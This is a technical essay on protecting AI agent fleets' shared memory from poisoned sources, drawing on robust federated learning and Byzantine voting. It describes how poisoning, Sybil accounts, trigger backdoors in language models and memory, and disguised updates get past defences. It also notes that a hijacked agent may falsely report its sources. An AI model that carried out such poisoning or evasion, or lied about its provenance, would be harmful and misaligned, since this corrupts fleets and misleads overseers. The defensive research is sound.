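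A vote needs this condition for the same reason that it needs an honest majority. Suppose two groups on the list together include every participant. The first group says that certificate checks should be on, and the remaining participants, who all belong to the second group, say they should be off. The server cannot know which answer is right, because the list allows either side to have failed.

The server can always find the correct answer if no two groups on the list cover everyone and every participant that hasn't failed gives that answer. It looks for an answer where one group contains everyone who disagrees. The correct answer passes this test because only failed participants disagree with it, and one group contains them all. A wrong answer can't pass because every participant that hasn't failed disagrees with it. If one group contained all of those participants, that group and the one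 containing the failed participants would cover everyone.

Other tasks need stricter conditions. Hirt and Maurer show that if corrupted parties follow the protocol and only try to learn secrets, perfectly secure multiparty computation is possible if and only if no two groups together include every party. If corrupted parties can do anything, no three groups may together include every party.

Malkhi and Reiter's replicated data requires that no four groups of servers that could fail together include all the servers between them, because some servers may never respond. A client that writes a new value may miss one group, and a client that reads it later may miss another. A third group may return false values. If the remaining servers all fit into a fourth group, the reader can't rule out that their values are false too. A lesson store with a trusted server that receives every vote avoids these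 complications.

### Counting sources instead of agents

None of these papers covers AI agents or web pages, so applying their lists to a lesson store is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Agents that learned a claim from the same page can fail together, so the readers of each page form a group.

For example, six agents might vote on the certificate rule after learning about the payment service from three pages, with two agents reading each page. The attacker controls at most one page. Any two pages account for only four of the six agents, so the condition holds. If the two readers of one page say "off" and the other four agents say "on", the server can accept "on", because "off" could be correct only if the other two pages were both poisoned.

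Now suppose four of the six agents read one page and the other two read another. If the four say "off" and the two say "on", either page could be the poisoned one, and no rule can determine which. A majority vote would still return "off", but only because more agents read that page, which doesn't make the page more reliable.

The outcome changes again if the last two agents read different pages, so that one page has four readers and the other two have one each. The vote is still four to two for "off". One poisoned page could explain the four wrong agents if "on" is correct, but it would take two to explain the two wrong agents if "off" is correct. Since the attacker controls at most one page, the correct answer is "on", even though most agents answered "off".

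In this last case, the rule is equivalent to giving each page one vote. Malkhi and Reiter use the same idea for servers in local clusters when at most one cluster can fail at a time, treating each cluster as a single participant regardless of how many servers it contains. For a fleet in which each agent learned from one page, *n* becomes the number of pages and *f* becomes the number that an attacker can control. With three pages, the fleet can tolerate one poisoned page, however many agents it has.

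The list can also include malicious agents. Suppose the attacker controls at most one page and at most one agent. Each group then consists of all the readers of one page plus any one other agent. The condition holds only if at least three agents remain after the server sets aside the readers of any two pages. Three pages with two readers each are no longer enough, because only two agents remain, but three pages with three readers each are.

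Having each agent read several pages can make the fleet less safe, if we cautiously assume that an agent might believe any poisoned page it reads. Suppose each of the six agents reads two of the three pages, so that every page has four readers. One poisoned page can then mislead four agents, and the readers of any two pages include all six, so the condition fails. The agents could avoid this problem by not voting when their pages disagree. If one page is poisoned, its four readers would then abstain and the other two agents would vote correctly.

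Long lists can be hard to work with. Hirt notes that natural lists often grow exponentially with the number of participants, and according to the paper with Maurer, some lists require any secure protocol to be exponentially long. A list based on pages is shorter to describe, because the server can store who read each page and work out the combinations as needed. If 100 pages bear on a claim and an attacker may control any three, there are 161,700 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. If the attacker may control any ten, there are about 17 trillion.

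### What the fleet has to know

Counting by source requires the fleet to record which agents learned from which pages, directly or indirectly. An agent that took the certificate rule from the lesson store belongs in the same group as the agent that found it on the page, even if it never opened the page. If the server counted the two as separate sources, one page could gain a vote each time another agent repeated the lesson.

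Different pages may also have a common origin. Ten tutorials that copied the same mistaken example count as one source, even though they have different addresses and authors, and so do several websites owned by one company. Malkhi and Reiter's examples suggest grouping sources by what a single break-in or a single owner could change. For web pages, the groups might be based on owner, hosting provider and the document the pages were copied from.

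The fleet also needs a limit on how many sources an attacker controls, which raises the problem of choosing *f* again, this time for sources. Anyone can publish ten new pages for very little money, just as an attacker can register ten fake clients where nobody checks identities. Comment sections make the problem worse, because an attacker can post the same claim on many established websites without owning any of them.

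But some sources are much harder to control than others. Taking over a payment company's documentation probably requires a break-in or an insider, so the difficulty of an attack matters again. If a fleet counted only such sources, it might be reasonable to assume that at most one or two are compromised. But the fleet would have to give up lessons from blogs and forums, at least for claims as sensitive as the certificate rule, and sometimes only blogs and forums may describe a recent fault.

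Many topics won't have enough independent sources. Tolerating one poisoned source takes at least three independent ones, and the payment company's documentation may be the only reliable description of its service. All the agents that write about the service then depend on that documentation, and if it is wrong, no way of counting their votes can reveal the error.

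## What if every honest agent's experience is partly poisoned?

If each agent in a fleet reads hundreds of pages, each will probably read a few poisoned ones. Byzantine guarantees assume that every participant is either bad, and counts toward *f*, or good, with sound data. Neither description fits these agents. If a defender counts them all as bad, *f* equals *n* and there is no guarantee. The guarantee holds if the defender counts them all as good, but it only keeps the result close to the honest average, which is now contaminated too.

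Early work excluded this case. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) assumes that Byzantine machines can collude and know everything about the system, but cannot corrupt the data on working machines. Its method also tolerates corrupted data, but only on a limited number of machines. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024) allows for partial corruption by defining a client's noise level as the corrupted share of its data, but some of its clients are still clean.

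### A shift that the server cannot see

Suppose ten honest clients each report the average of their own 100 measurements. Without an attack, the reports would be 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. An attacker then adds 5 to ten of each client's measurements. This raises every report by 0.5, so the server receives values between 1.3 and 1.7. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest reports returns 1.5.

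The poisoning raises every report by 0.5, so none stands out. The formal guarantee still holds, because the shift changes neither the result's distance from the honest average nor the variation among the reports. Choosing a larger *f* doesn't help either. Even if the server dropped four values from each end, it would still get 1.5.

Clients can do better than the server because they see their individual measurements, while the server receives only one number from each client. Suppose a client's 100 measurements were originally half 0.5 and half 1.5. After the attack, it has 45 of each, plus ten that are 5.5 or more. If it drops its ten highest and ten lowest measurements, leaving 35 of 0.5 and 45 of 1.5, it reports their mean, 1.06. This reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.06.

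An error of 0.06 remains because the client also dropped ten honest low values. If all clients hold similar data, they will be wrong by about the same amount in the same direction, and adding more clients won't change that.

### An error that more contributors cannot reduce

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2024 paper. They allow up to *f* of the *n* participants to have fully poisoned data. Each of the others holds *m* data points, and an attacker can corrupt any *b* of them without anyone knowing which. The researchers measure the error against the *m* − *b* clean points, so a result that matches contaminated reports no longer counts as a success. The best achievable error is then of order

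$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2+\frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right).$$

The part with *f* is the error already described for fully poisoned participants. In the part with *b*, σ² limits how much a single participant's clean data points differ, measured as the average squared distance between the gradient for one clean point and the gradient for all of that participant's clean data. This is different from ζ², which describes disagreement between participants.

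The part with *b* doesn't depend on *n*, the number of participants. Random errors shrink as more people contribute because they point in different directions and partly cancel, but an attacker can push everyone's data in the same direction. Pooling ten datasets that are each 10% poisoned produces a larger dataset that is still 10% poisoned.

The proof uses the extreme case in which all participants have the same dataset, so the whole fleet has no more information than one participant. With σ = μ = 1, suppose that dataset contains 90 zeros and ten sixes, and an attacker may have corrupted ten of the 100 values. If the sixes are false, the correct answer is 0. If the sixes are genuine and the attacker replaced ten other values with zeros, the clean data are 80 zeros and ten sixes, with an average of 0.67.

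Nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. The safest answer is halfway between, at 0.33, which gives an error of 1/36 under the loss function used in the proof, (θ − *x*)²/4. Adding more participants with this same dataset would not change the error. A participant that trims ten values from each end would answer 0, which is correct if the sixes are false but gives an error of 1/9 if they are genuine. For an agent, the sixes could represent a rare but real exception, such as a supplier whose system works differently on the last day of the month.

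### Filtering before the summary

The method that achieves this order of error trims twice. In every round, each honest participant computes a gradient for each of its data points and sends the server the trimmed mean of these gradients, with *b* values dropped from each end. The server then takes the trimmed mean of the *n* reports as before. Each participant has to process its entire dataset in every round, whereas ordinary training usually samples a few points at a time.

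The two steps correct different errors. The server's step keeps the result close to the average of the honest reports. Only the participant's step keeps each honest report close to that participant's clean data. After long training, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\Bigl[(1+3\lambda)\,\lambda'\sigma^2+3\lambda\,\zeta^2\Bigr].$$

Here λ is the trimmed mean's robustness factor for the server, given earlier as κ, and λ' is the same factor inside one participant, with *b* and *m* in place of *f* and *n*. With ten corrupted points out of 100 and no fully bad participants, the limit is 0.84 when σ = μ = 1, about 30 times the unavoidable error of 1/36. The limit and the unavoidable error therefore grow in the same way but differ in size. Because the formula multiplies λ' by 1 + 3λ, fully bad participants also amplify the effect of corrupted points on the limit. If two of ten participants are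 fully bad, the part of the limit that depends on σ² becomes nine times as large, and the limit holds even if those two send arbitrary updates.

For an agent, the data points are what it reads or observes about a claim, and the report is the lesson it writes. Suppose ten agents each read five pages about the payment service, and one page in each set contains the false rule about certificates. If the agents record every special requirement they find, all ten store the false rule and the server receives a unanimous vote for it. If each agent first compares its five pages and keeps only what most of them support, none stores the rule. The server's voting rule makes no difference in either case.

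However, many agents have nothing to compare. HERMES, for example, can write a skill after a single unfamiliar job. An agent needs at least three independent observations to outvote one bad one. It would therefore have to wait before saving anything, and the fleet would learn more slowly. It would also have to count pages rather than statements, since an attacker can repeat a claim many times on one page.

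Somebody must also choose *b*. As with *f*, setting it too low lets poison through, and setting it too high discards true but unusual experience.

### Concentrated or spread out

An attacker who can corrupt a fixed amount of data may do more damage by concentrating the corruption in a few participants' datasets. Suppose ten participants each hold 100 data points and the attacker can corrupt 100 points in total. Corrupting one participant's entire dataset causes an error of order 0.1ζ²/μ, while corrupting ten points in every dataset causes an error of order 0.1σ²/μ. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrated poisoning is the greater threat in practice, because participants' datasets often differ widely.

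It is less clear which would be worse for a fleet of agents. A fleet of specialists resembles the case with widely differing datasets. But copies of one model that do similar work may differ little from one another, while each has a wide variety of experiences. In that case ζ² could be smaller than σ², and spreading the poison would do more harm.

The comparison also assumes that honest participants trim their own data. If they don't, the effect of partial poisoning has no upper limit, because one extreme value can move a participant's plain average as far as the attacker likes, and the attacker can do this to every participant. An agent that saves lessons without comparing its sources is closer to this case.

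### Honest batches that are slightly wrong

A separate line of research allows honest participants to be wrong by up to a fixed amount. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) considers how to learn how often each word follows a given phrase from what millions of people type on their phones. Each person supplies a batch of *k* samples, too few to learn from alone. A fraction ε of the batches may contain anything, and whoever writes them may see all the good batches first.

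The distribution behind each good batch may differ from the true one by up to η, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If the true chances of two words are 50% each and a person's are 60% and 40%, η is 0.1. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) includes this allowance to cover honest differences between users. But the mathematics depends only on the size of the deviation, so it also covers honest participants whose data an attacker has partly replaced. If the attacker replaced a tenth of each participant's data, η is at most 0.1.

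Qiao and Valiant found a method with an error of order

$$\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}},$$

and proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many batches. Their exact lower limit is 2η + ε/√(2*k*). This measures error by adding up the differences for all words, which counts each misplaced percentage point twice, once where it is missing and once where it has appeared. The 2η therefore means that a share η of the probability may be in the wrong place.

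Larger batches help against malicious participants. A small difference between two distributions is easier to detect over many samples, so a false batch has to stay closer to the truth to pass as genuine. If each batch has 100 samples and 5% of batches are malicious, the malicious batches add less than 0.002 of misplaced probability to the lower limit. Honest batches with η = 0.1 add 0.1, more than 50 times as much, and neither more participants nor larger batches reduce that amount.

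The lower limit applies to deviations in general, and an attacker who replaces a tenth of the data cannot produce every deviation of that size, but some error remains. Suppose 10% of every agent's records say that a connection failed with certificate checks on. If the attacker invented all of those records, the true rate is zero. If the attacker instead replaced a random tenth of the records with reports of success, the true rate is 11.1%. The fleet's best guess is the midpoint, 5.6%, which could be off by about 5.6 percentage points in either direction.

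Later research has made the method faster but cannot remove this term. According to *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019), Qiao and Valiant's general algorithm takes exponential time. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) bounds the error when honest batches deviate by up to ω, and the bound still includes ω in full.

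*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) models each batch as either entirely clean or, with probability ε, arbitrary. For data with finite variance and batches of equal size *k*, the squared error from contamination is of order ε/*k*, apart from logarithmic factors, so making batches ten times as large reduces it to about a tenth. If an attacker instead corrupts 10% of every batch, the amount of corrupted data grows with the batch. Ng and colleagues also mention a recent paper by Aliakbarpour and others that combines entirely bad batches with contamination in the good ones.

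### A small average error can hide a complete failure

Like the bound for fully poisoned data, these results measure average error over everything the participants do. Suppose a fleet handles 1,000 tasks, five of which involve the payment service. If the false rule about certificates makes all five fail, the fleet's overall success rate falls by only half a percentage point, which is within a guarantee that allows an average error of 1%.

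*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes this kind of goal as falling between lowering a model's accuracy everywhere and attacking one particular input. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports examples from models that classify people. In one dataset, poisoning lowered accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a dataset of faces, it lowered accuracy for the most vulnerable group from 100% to 60%.

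A tiny share of bad data can be enough to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but it was no better protected.

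In the error formula, adding clean data reduces the average error by making *b*/*m* smaller. But adding clean data didn't prevent the triggered failure, presumably because the clean documents didn't contain the trigger and so didn't train the models to respond to it differently. Further training on clean data did slowly weaken a similar attack that made a model switch from English to German.

These experiments concern training data, but *MemPoison* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents' memories. An attacker plants a record through ordinary-looking conversations, which has no effect until a later query contains the trigger. Memory systems often reword what they store, so the attack disguises the trigger as a name, because language models tend to copy names exactly. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases, while accuracy on harmless queries held up. The payment service's name could work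 as a trigger without disguise, since most questions about the service will contain it.

An attacker may be able to make a model get one chosen case wrong without using false data. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, studied an attacker who can change a share *p* of the data from each of *k* of the *n* participants. Whenever the attacker controls the next example, they draw a genuine one and simulate the rest of the training. They tend to keep the example if the resulting model gets the chosen case wrong, and otherwise draw again. The poisoned data contain no wrong labels if the original data contain none, so a filter that looks for false statements would find nothing.

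If there was already some chance of a mistake on the chosen case, the attacker can raise it by at least the order of *pk*/*n*. This minimum is small, and it is the same whether the attacker controls a tenth of everyone's data or all the data of a tenth of the participants. If the model would get the case wrong 20% of the time, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker controlling a tenth of everyone's data can raise that to about 20.8%. Some systems may be much easier to mislead, but the theorem doesn't show that.

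Very small topics may also be hard to poison. In *Fragile Giants* (2024), attacks on the smallest groups in two datasets did almost no damage, even with more poison. In a dataset of online comments, the average damage at the same attack intensity was 48% for a group of 314 examples and 79% for a group of 5,541. The models did not extend the poisoned behaviour to all of a very small group.

A lesson store probably doesn't offer this protection. A trained model has to learn from examples which cases belong together, but a written lesson can name the payment service directly. The store then retrieves that lesson for similar tasks, even if it also holds many thousands of sound lessons on other subjects.

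As with votes, a defender therefore has to count the corrupted share separately for each topic. If an agent has read 1,000 pages and one is poisoned, its corrupted share is 0.1%. But if only two of those pages concern the payment service and one of them is the poisoned page, the share on that topic is 50%, which is too high for trimming because trimming requires less than half.

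## Do identity checks, reputation and proofs of correct execution still protect the pool?

Rules for combining and trimming contributions apply to what participants send. A server can also check who the participants are, whether they did the prescribed work and how they have behaved before. A lesson store needs these checks because some of its contributors may be malicious. But the agent that recorded the certificate rule in good faith could pass them all, since it has a valid identity, followed its instructions and may have an excellent record.

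### Registered agents and fake accounts

Authentication ties each lesson to the agent that wrote it. In a typical design, every agent signs its lessons with a secret key, and the store rejects anything without a valid signature from a registered agent. This prevents outsiders from writing to the store and agents from writing in each other's names.

Registration also makes it harder for one attacker to join under many names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows how few fake clients an attacker may need. Ten honest clients, each with images of a different digit, trained a model to read handwritten digits. Adding one fake client with images of 1s labelled as 7s made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two fake clients, the figure was 96.2%. The two fake clients outnumbered the one honest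 client that had images of 1s.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. Registered participants can still remain anonymous, because *FedPoP* (2025) lets a client prove that it took part in training without revealing which client it is.

Counting by source depends on identity checks too. In the earlier example with three pages and three readers each, the fleet could tolerate one poisoned page and one malicious agent. If the attacker could register three fake agents, they and the three readers of the poisoned page would tie with the six other readers, and the server couldn't determine which side was right.

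A deceived agent passes every identity check because it is who it claims to be. Its signature proves that it wrote the certificate rule and will help someone find its other lessons later, but it doesn't prove that the page the rule came from was accurate.

### Contributors that look too much alike

Fung and colleagues assume that an attacker can get past account checks, and their defence, FoolsGold, looks for fake clients by their behaviour. Fake clients share an aim, so over time their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients with different data. The server adds up each client's past updates into a vector $H_i$ and gives the client a preliminary weight of

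$$\alpha_i = 1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(H_i,H_j).$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A client with a near-twin therefore gets a weight close to 0. The server divides all the weights by the largest one and then exaggerates the differences between them. With the setting that Fung and colleagues used, and one client that resembles nobody, a client whose closest match has a cosine above about 0.62 ends up with no influence. One whose closest match is below about 0.38 counts in full. (A further correction, which these figures leave out, protects some honest clients that happen to resemble a fake one.)

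Even a version of FoolsGold that compared only the current round's updates blocked an attack by 990 fake clients on a system with ten honest ones. The trimmed mean can't do this because it needs an honest majority. FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates resemble each other, so it did worst against a lone attacker. In one such test, on network traffic, it also penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker.

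Agents that copy the false certificate rule from the same page will look like one attacker's fake accounts, and reducing their influence would be right. But honest agents also agree when they are correct. Suppose three agents copied the false rule, four learned from the official documentation that checks must stay on, and one misread a forum post and wrote something else. FoolsGold would reduce the weight of the first seven because their contributions resemble each other's within each group, and could leave the eighth with most of the influence.

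Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with honest clients whose data all came from the same mix, and attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Each client trained on random samples, so the honest updates had enough noise to differ from one another. Short factual lessons have much less of this noise. Copies of one model may describe the same fact in nearly the same words, and two votes for the same answer are identical. FoolsGold would probably make more mistakes with lessons than with gradients, but this follows from how it works, not from a test on agents.

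Attackers can also disguise the resemblance. Fung and colleagues describe two fake clients that add opposite noise to their updates, so that the updates look different but the noise cancels out when they are added together. Someone who controls web pages could publish the false rule in several wordings, and the agents that read them would write different-looking lessons.

### What a proof of correct training proves

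A participant can prove, rather than just claim, that it ran the prescribed program. One method uses an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operating system can't read. As *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains, an enclave can issue a report with a fingerprint of the running code, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses. The recipient still has to know what that code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the report alone can't show that secret code is trustworthy.

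Another method is to repeat some of the work. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, check a federated client's training in these steps:

1. Before training, the client pays a deposit and publishes a commitment to its data. The commitment hides the data but prevents the client from changing them later.
2. In each round, the client computes its gradient and commits to that as well.
3. The system then picks some of the training steps at random, and a committee recomputes them in encrypted form, without seeing the data.
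4. The committee accepts small differences between the two results, because different computing environments round numbers differently. It has measured the usual size of these differences in advance on honest runs.
5. A client that fails the check loses its deposit, and the server leaves out its update.

In attack tests on three models, no false update both passed the check and had its intended effect, and the check rejected no honest update. The attacks included updates that Su and colleagues had optimised to stay within the accepted differences. These tests checked every step, which would be slow in practice. For a small workload with five clients, Su and colleagues estimate that checking every step would take 32 minutes and checking 1% of them would take 19 seconds. However, checking fewer steps makes cheating easier. A client that skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds has a 63% chance of getting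 caught if the committee checks 1% of the rounds, and 99.4% if it checks 5%.

Su and colleagues say that OPFL doesn't judge whether a client's data are sound. In one of their tests, swapping the labels on examples during training never succeeded, because the committee recomputed the step with the original labels. But if a client had committed to the false labels from the start, the committee would have obtained the same gradient and accepted it. A deceived agent is like that client, because the false rule was part of its input before it did any work.

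Such a proof still prevents a malicious participant from sending arbitrary updates, so it can attack only by poisoning its data. How much this restriction helps depends on the measure. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that fully poisoned data can cause an average error of the same order as arbitrary updates. Boudou and colleagues give a better guarantee, but it requires limited updates and data fixed in advance. OPFL directly enforces the requirement for fixed data, and it also limits updates if the loss function limits the length of honest gradients. An agent that browses the live web can't meet the fixed-data requirement, because it can't commit to pages it hasn't opened yet.

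The server can also prove that it did its work correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for anyone to verify that the server compared the updates, excluded the outliers and combined the rest as promised, without seeing the individual updates. Average accuracy fell by less than 4% under the attacks tested. Most Byzantine guarantees require participants to trust that the server is honest, and this proof removes that requirement. A fleet could use a similar proof to show that it counted the votes on certificate checks correctly. But if most of the voters had read the attacker's page, the false rule would win and the proof would still be valid, because it covers only the count.

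### Attested agents

Proofs of this kind are harder to provide for language-model agents. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares cryptographic proofs, enclaves and repeated execution, and finds none sufficient for agents that reach their model through a company's online service. Cryptographic proofs suit small components better than models with billions of parameters, and enclaves would require the company to change how it runs the service. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists attested execution of agents' actions as an open gap.

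*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) has the more modest aim of proving that an agent produced an answer with a published safety filter in place. It runs the filter and the developer's private agent together in an enclave, and passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter. Each answer comes with a signed document as proof. This would expose a developer who advertises a filter but leaves it out.

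Proof that a filter ran protects the pool only as well as the filter detects attacks. The best detector in Dash and colleagues' tests caught 42.5% of the attacks that contained no explicit markers. Even with perfect proof that this detector had read the attacker's page, the other 57.5% would go undetected. *AEX* (2026), which attests the answers of online language models, explicitly excludes truthfulness and factual correctness from what it proves.

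### A good record until the poisoned page

A reputation system gives more influence to contributors that have behaved well. *SuperLocalMemory*, a memory system for agents from several developers, does this with a trust score for each agent, and by default blocks an agent from writing or deleting when its score falls below 0.3. In the evaluation, the score is

$$t=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where α grows with evidence of good behaviour and β with evidence of bad behaviour. Agents start with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.667. Each test used ten simulated agents that performed 200 operations each, and good agents ended at about 0.9 or higher. The paper lists three types of memory poisoning, and the table compares them with the tests.

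| Type of attack | What the evaluation tested | Bad agent's final score |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious agent writes false records directly | One poisoner among nine good agents | 0.048 |
| An agent stores bad content from an outside source | Nothing | none |
| An agent earns trust and then turns bad | 100 normal operations, then contradictory content | 0.249 |

The reputation score worked against the agents that kept lying. It was slower to stop the agent that turned bad, which had a score of 0.902 before it turned. If that agent's later operations added bad evidence at a steady rate and no good evidence, it would have carried out about 77 more operations before the system blocked it.

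A test for deceived agents is missing. Detecting them requires a record of where content came from, but the four fields stored with each memory don't identify the source web page. They record the agent that created the memory, the protocol that agent used to connect, the agent's trust score at the time, and a history of changes.

The paper also describes a different scoring rule from the one it tested. Under this rule, agents start at 1.0, and each signal moves the score by a small amount that shrinks as signals accumulate. Flagged content lowers the score by at most 0.03. For an agent with a full score and 100 earlier signals, one flagged record would lower the score by 0.015. Blocking the agent would take about 53 such records in a row, but a deceived agent may write only one.

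Somebody also has to notice that the record is false. Otherwise, the certificate rule might even raise the writer's score, because the system rewards consistent writes and penalises those that contradict existing ones. So if several agents have already stored the false rule, the next agent to report correctly that checks must stay on could lose trust.

Excluding deceived agents would usually do more harm than good. In the fleet where 80 agents read the page and about 27 stored the false rule, suppose each of the 27 had also contributed 50 sound lessons. Excluding them and everything they wrote would remove 27 false lessons and 1,350 sound ones, and the remaining agents and any replacements could still read the page. Exclusion makes much more sense for a malicious agent, since its next lesson may well be false too.

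### Defences that need a memory

Some defences use a participant's history to detect attacks rather than to reward good behaviour. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) gives an example with five cameras, one of which is compromised and adds a small push in the wrong direction to each of its updates. Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, chose the compromised camera's update in about 35% of rounds at some attack strengths. A detector that added up each camera's deviations over time could catch it, because the small pushes accumulate.

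Karimireddy and colleagues prove that such a memory is necessary. If a method ignores which participant sent which update, its error can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long training continues. Here δ is the share of bad participants, σ² limits the random noise in honest updates, and μ again describes how steep the loss is. The theorem requires the number of bad participants to be at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

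If the bad participants can change in every round, the same limit applies to every method, even one that keeps a complete log of who sent what. An agent's past updates then reveal nothing about its next one, so the server does no better than if it received the updates in shuffled order.

The set of deceived agents can change in this way, because each poisoned page misleads whichever agents read it. A detector that relies on deviations accumulating over time would find little evidence in the history of an agent that wrote one false rule.

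### Bad sets that change

A long memory can do harm when the bad participants change. Dorfman and colleagues tested this with 17 workers, eight of them bad at any time, and chose a new bad group at random at regular intervals. The usual defence failed when it used a running average over roughly the last 100 rounds and the bad group changed every 100 rounds. With an average over roughly the last ten, it still performed well when the group changed every 20 rounds. Their own method, which has a much shorter memory, remained stable even with a change every five rounds.

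They mention data poisoning as a reason for such changes, since a worker may draw a clean example and then a poisoned one within the same round. In their method, each worker computes several gradients per round, and the server compares combined results based on different numbers of these gradients. If the results differ by more than honest noise would explain, the server falls back on a single gradient from each worker. The guarantee is weakened only by rounds in which the set of bad workers changes partway through. Changes between rounds don't weaken it, because the method starts afresh each round.

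If a round corresponds to one task, this suits an agent that reads clean pages on one task and a poisoned page on the next. But the theory assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution, which isn't true of a group of specialists. It also requires most workers to be honest throughout. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) also lets the set of bad devices change, but assumes that more than half of the devices are honest in every round.

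That majority can disappear in some rounds even if no client turns bad. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) studies systems in which only some clients take part in each round. Suppose ten of 100 clients are bad and five clients, chosen at random, take part. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least three of the five are bad is about 0.7%. Over 200 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 74%. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) adds that no combining rule can reliably separate good from bad updates in such a round if it uses only that round's updates.

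Maric and Abbas also consider bad clients that take part more often than honest ones. If *f* of *N* clients are bad, and bad and honest clients take part with probabilities $p_B$ and $p_H$, the bad share among the participants is roughly

$$\frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B+(N-f)\,p_H}.$$

A poisoned page can have the same effect as attackers who choose when to contribute, even though the deceived agents make no such choice. The agents that read about the payment service are also the most likely to write lessons about it. If ten of 100 agents are deceived and each has a 90% chance of writing on the subject, while the other 90 each have a 10% chance, about nine deceived agents and nine others will contribute, so the deceived tenth of the fleet will have about half of the votes.

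Maric and Abbas recommend waiting until enough clients have taken part and limiting the influence of those that take part unusually often. Waiting reduces the risk of a bad majority by chance, but it doesn't help if the agents that arrive in the meantime have read the same poisoned page. Limiting frequent contributors would restrain an attacker who floods the store, but in a fleet it would also restrict the specialists, who may be the only agents that know the subject.

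## What can a defender ask of an honest contributor that a malicious one would not give?

A malicious client in federated learning can train on invented data, and the server can't detect this because it never sees the data. The operator of an honest agent has no reason to hide what the agent read. A fleet's defender can therefore require a record of every page an agent drew a lesson from, and set rules for what agents may store.

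The runtime, the software that surrounds the model, can enforce both. It sends text to the model, runs the tools that the model requests and saves lessons to the store. A false web page may mislead the model, and hidden instructions may hijack it, but neither changes the runtime unless the agent has permission to edit it. In federated learning, a defender has to assume that an attacker who controls a client also controls its software.

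### A log outside the agent's reach

A defender can use the runtime's logs to trace where an agent learned a lesson. The runtime fetches the pages the agent reads, so it can log the address, the time and the exact text before the model sees any of it. Asking the agent is not enough, because models confuse the sources in their context and a hijacked agent may give a false answer on the attacker's orders.

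Finding out which text the model used is harder. Siu and colleagues define one function that traces where each input came from and another that identifies which inputs an action followed. They present both as ideals that real systems can only approximate, because a system has to infer much of this from the inner workings of a neural network.

The wording of a lesson doesn't reveal its source either. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined all 45 attack tasks in two benchmarks and found a plausible everyday reason for each. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment could be fraud or a routine update after a billing change. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory that judged a statement's reliability by its phrasing, and a confidently worded falsehood scored 0.96 out of 1.

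The log also has to be protected from the agent. In *SMSR* (2026), a server signs every legitimate memory entry with a secret key, and the store returns only entries with a valid signature. The operator keeps the key in a secrets manager or a hardware module, never in the application's code, so a hijacked agent can't forge an entry or alter an old one. But it can still ask the server to sign a false lesson. To keep such a lesson traceable, the runtime has to add the list of sources before the server signs, so that the signature also covers the list.

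A malicious operator can evade all of this by changing the runtime and signing a false log, so a provenance record is only as trustworthy as whoever runs the software that makes it. The record also weakens the privacy that federated learning was designed to protect, because a list of pages can reveal what an agent's user was working on.

### From the page to the lesson

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that carries a mark from an outside source into everything an agent derives from it. The certificate rule would pass through it as follows:

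1. A tool fetches the attacker's page. The runtime stores a fingerprint of the text and labels it as external.
2. The agent writes the certificate rule. The runtime lists the texts that were in the model's context as possible parents of the rule and estimates how strongly each one influenced it.
3. The rule takes the worst label among the parents with a strong influence. The runtime signs the entry, including the label and the list of parents, and adds it to a log in which even a deletion leaves a trace.
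4. Another agent loads the rule and later writes a summary. The rule is now a possible parent of the summary and passes on its label in the same way.
5. An agent tries to do something sensitive, such as sending money or running code. A gate checks the labels of the memory entries behind the action and can refuse it.

The labels are numbers from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A new entry *c* gets the label

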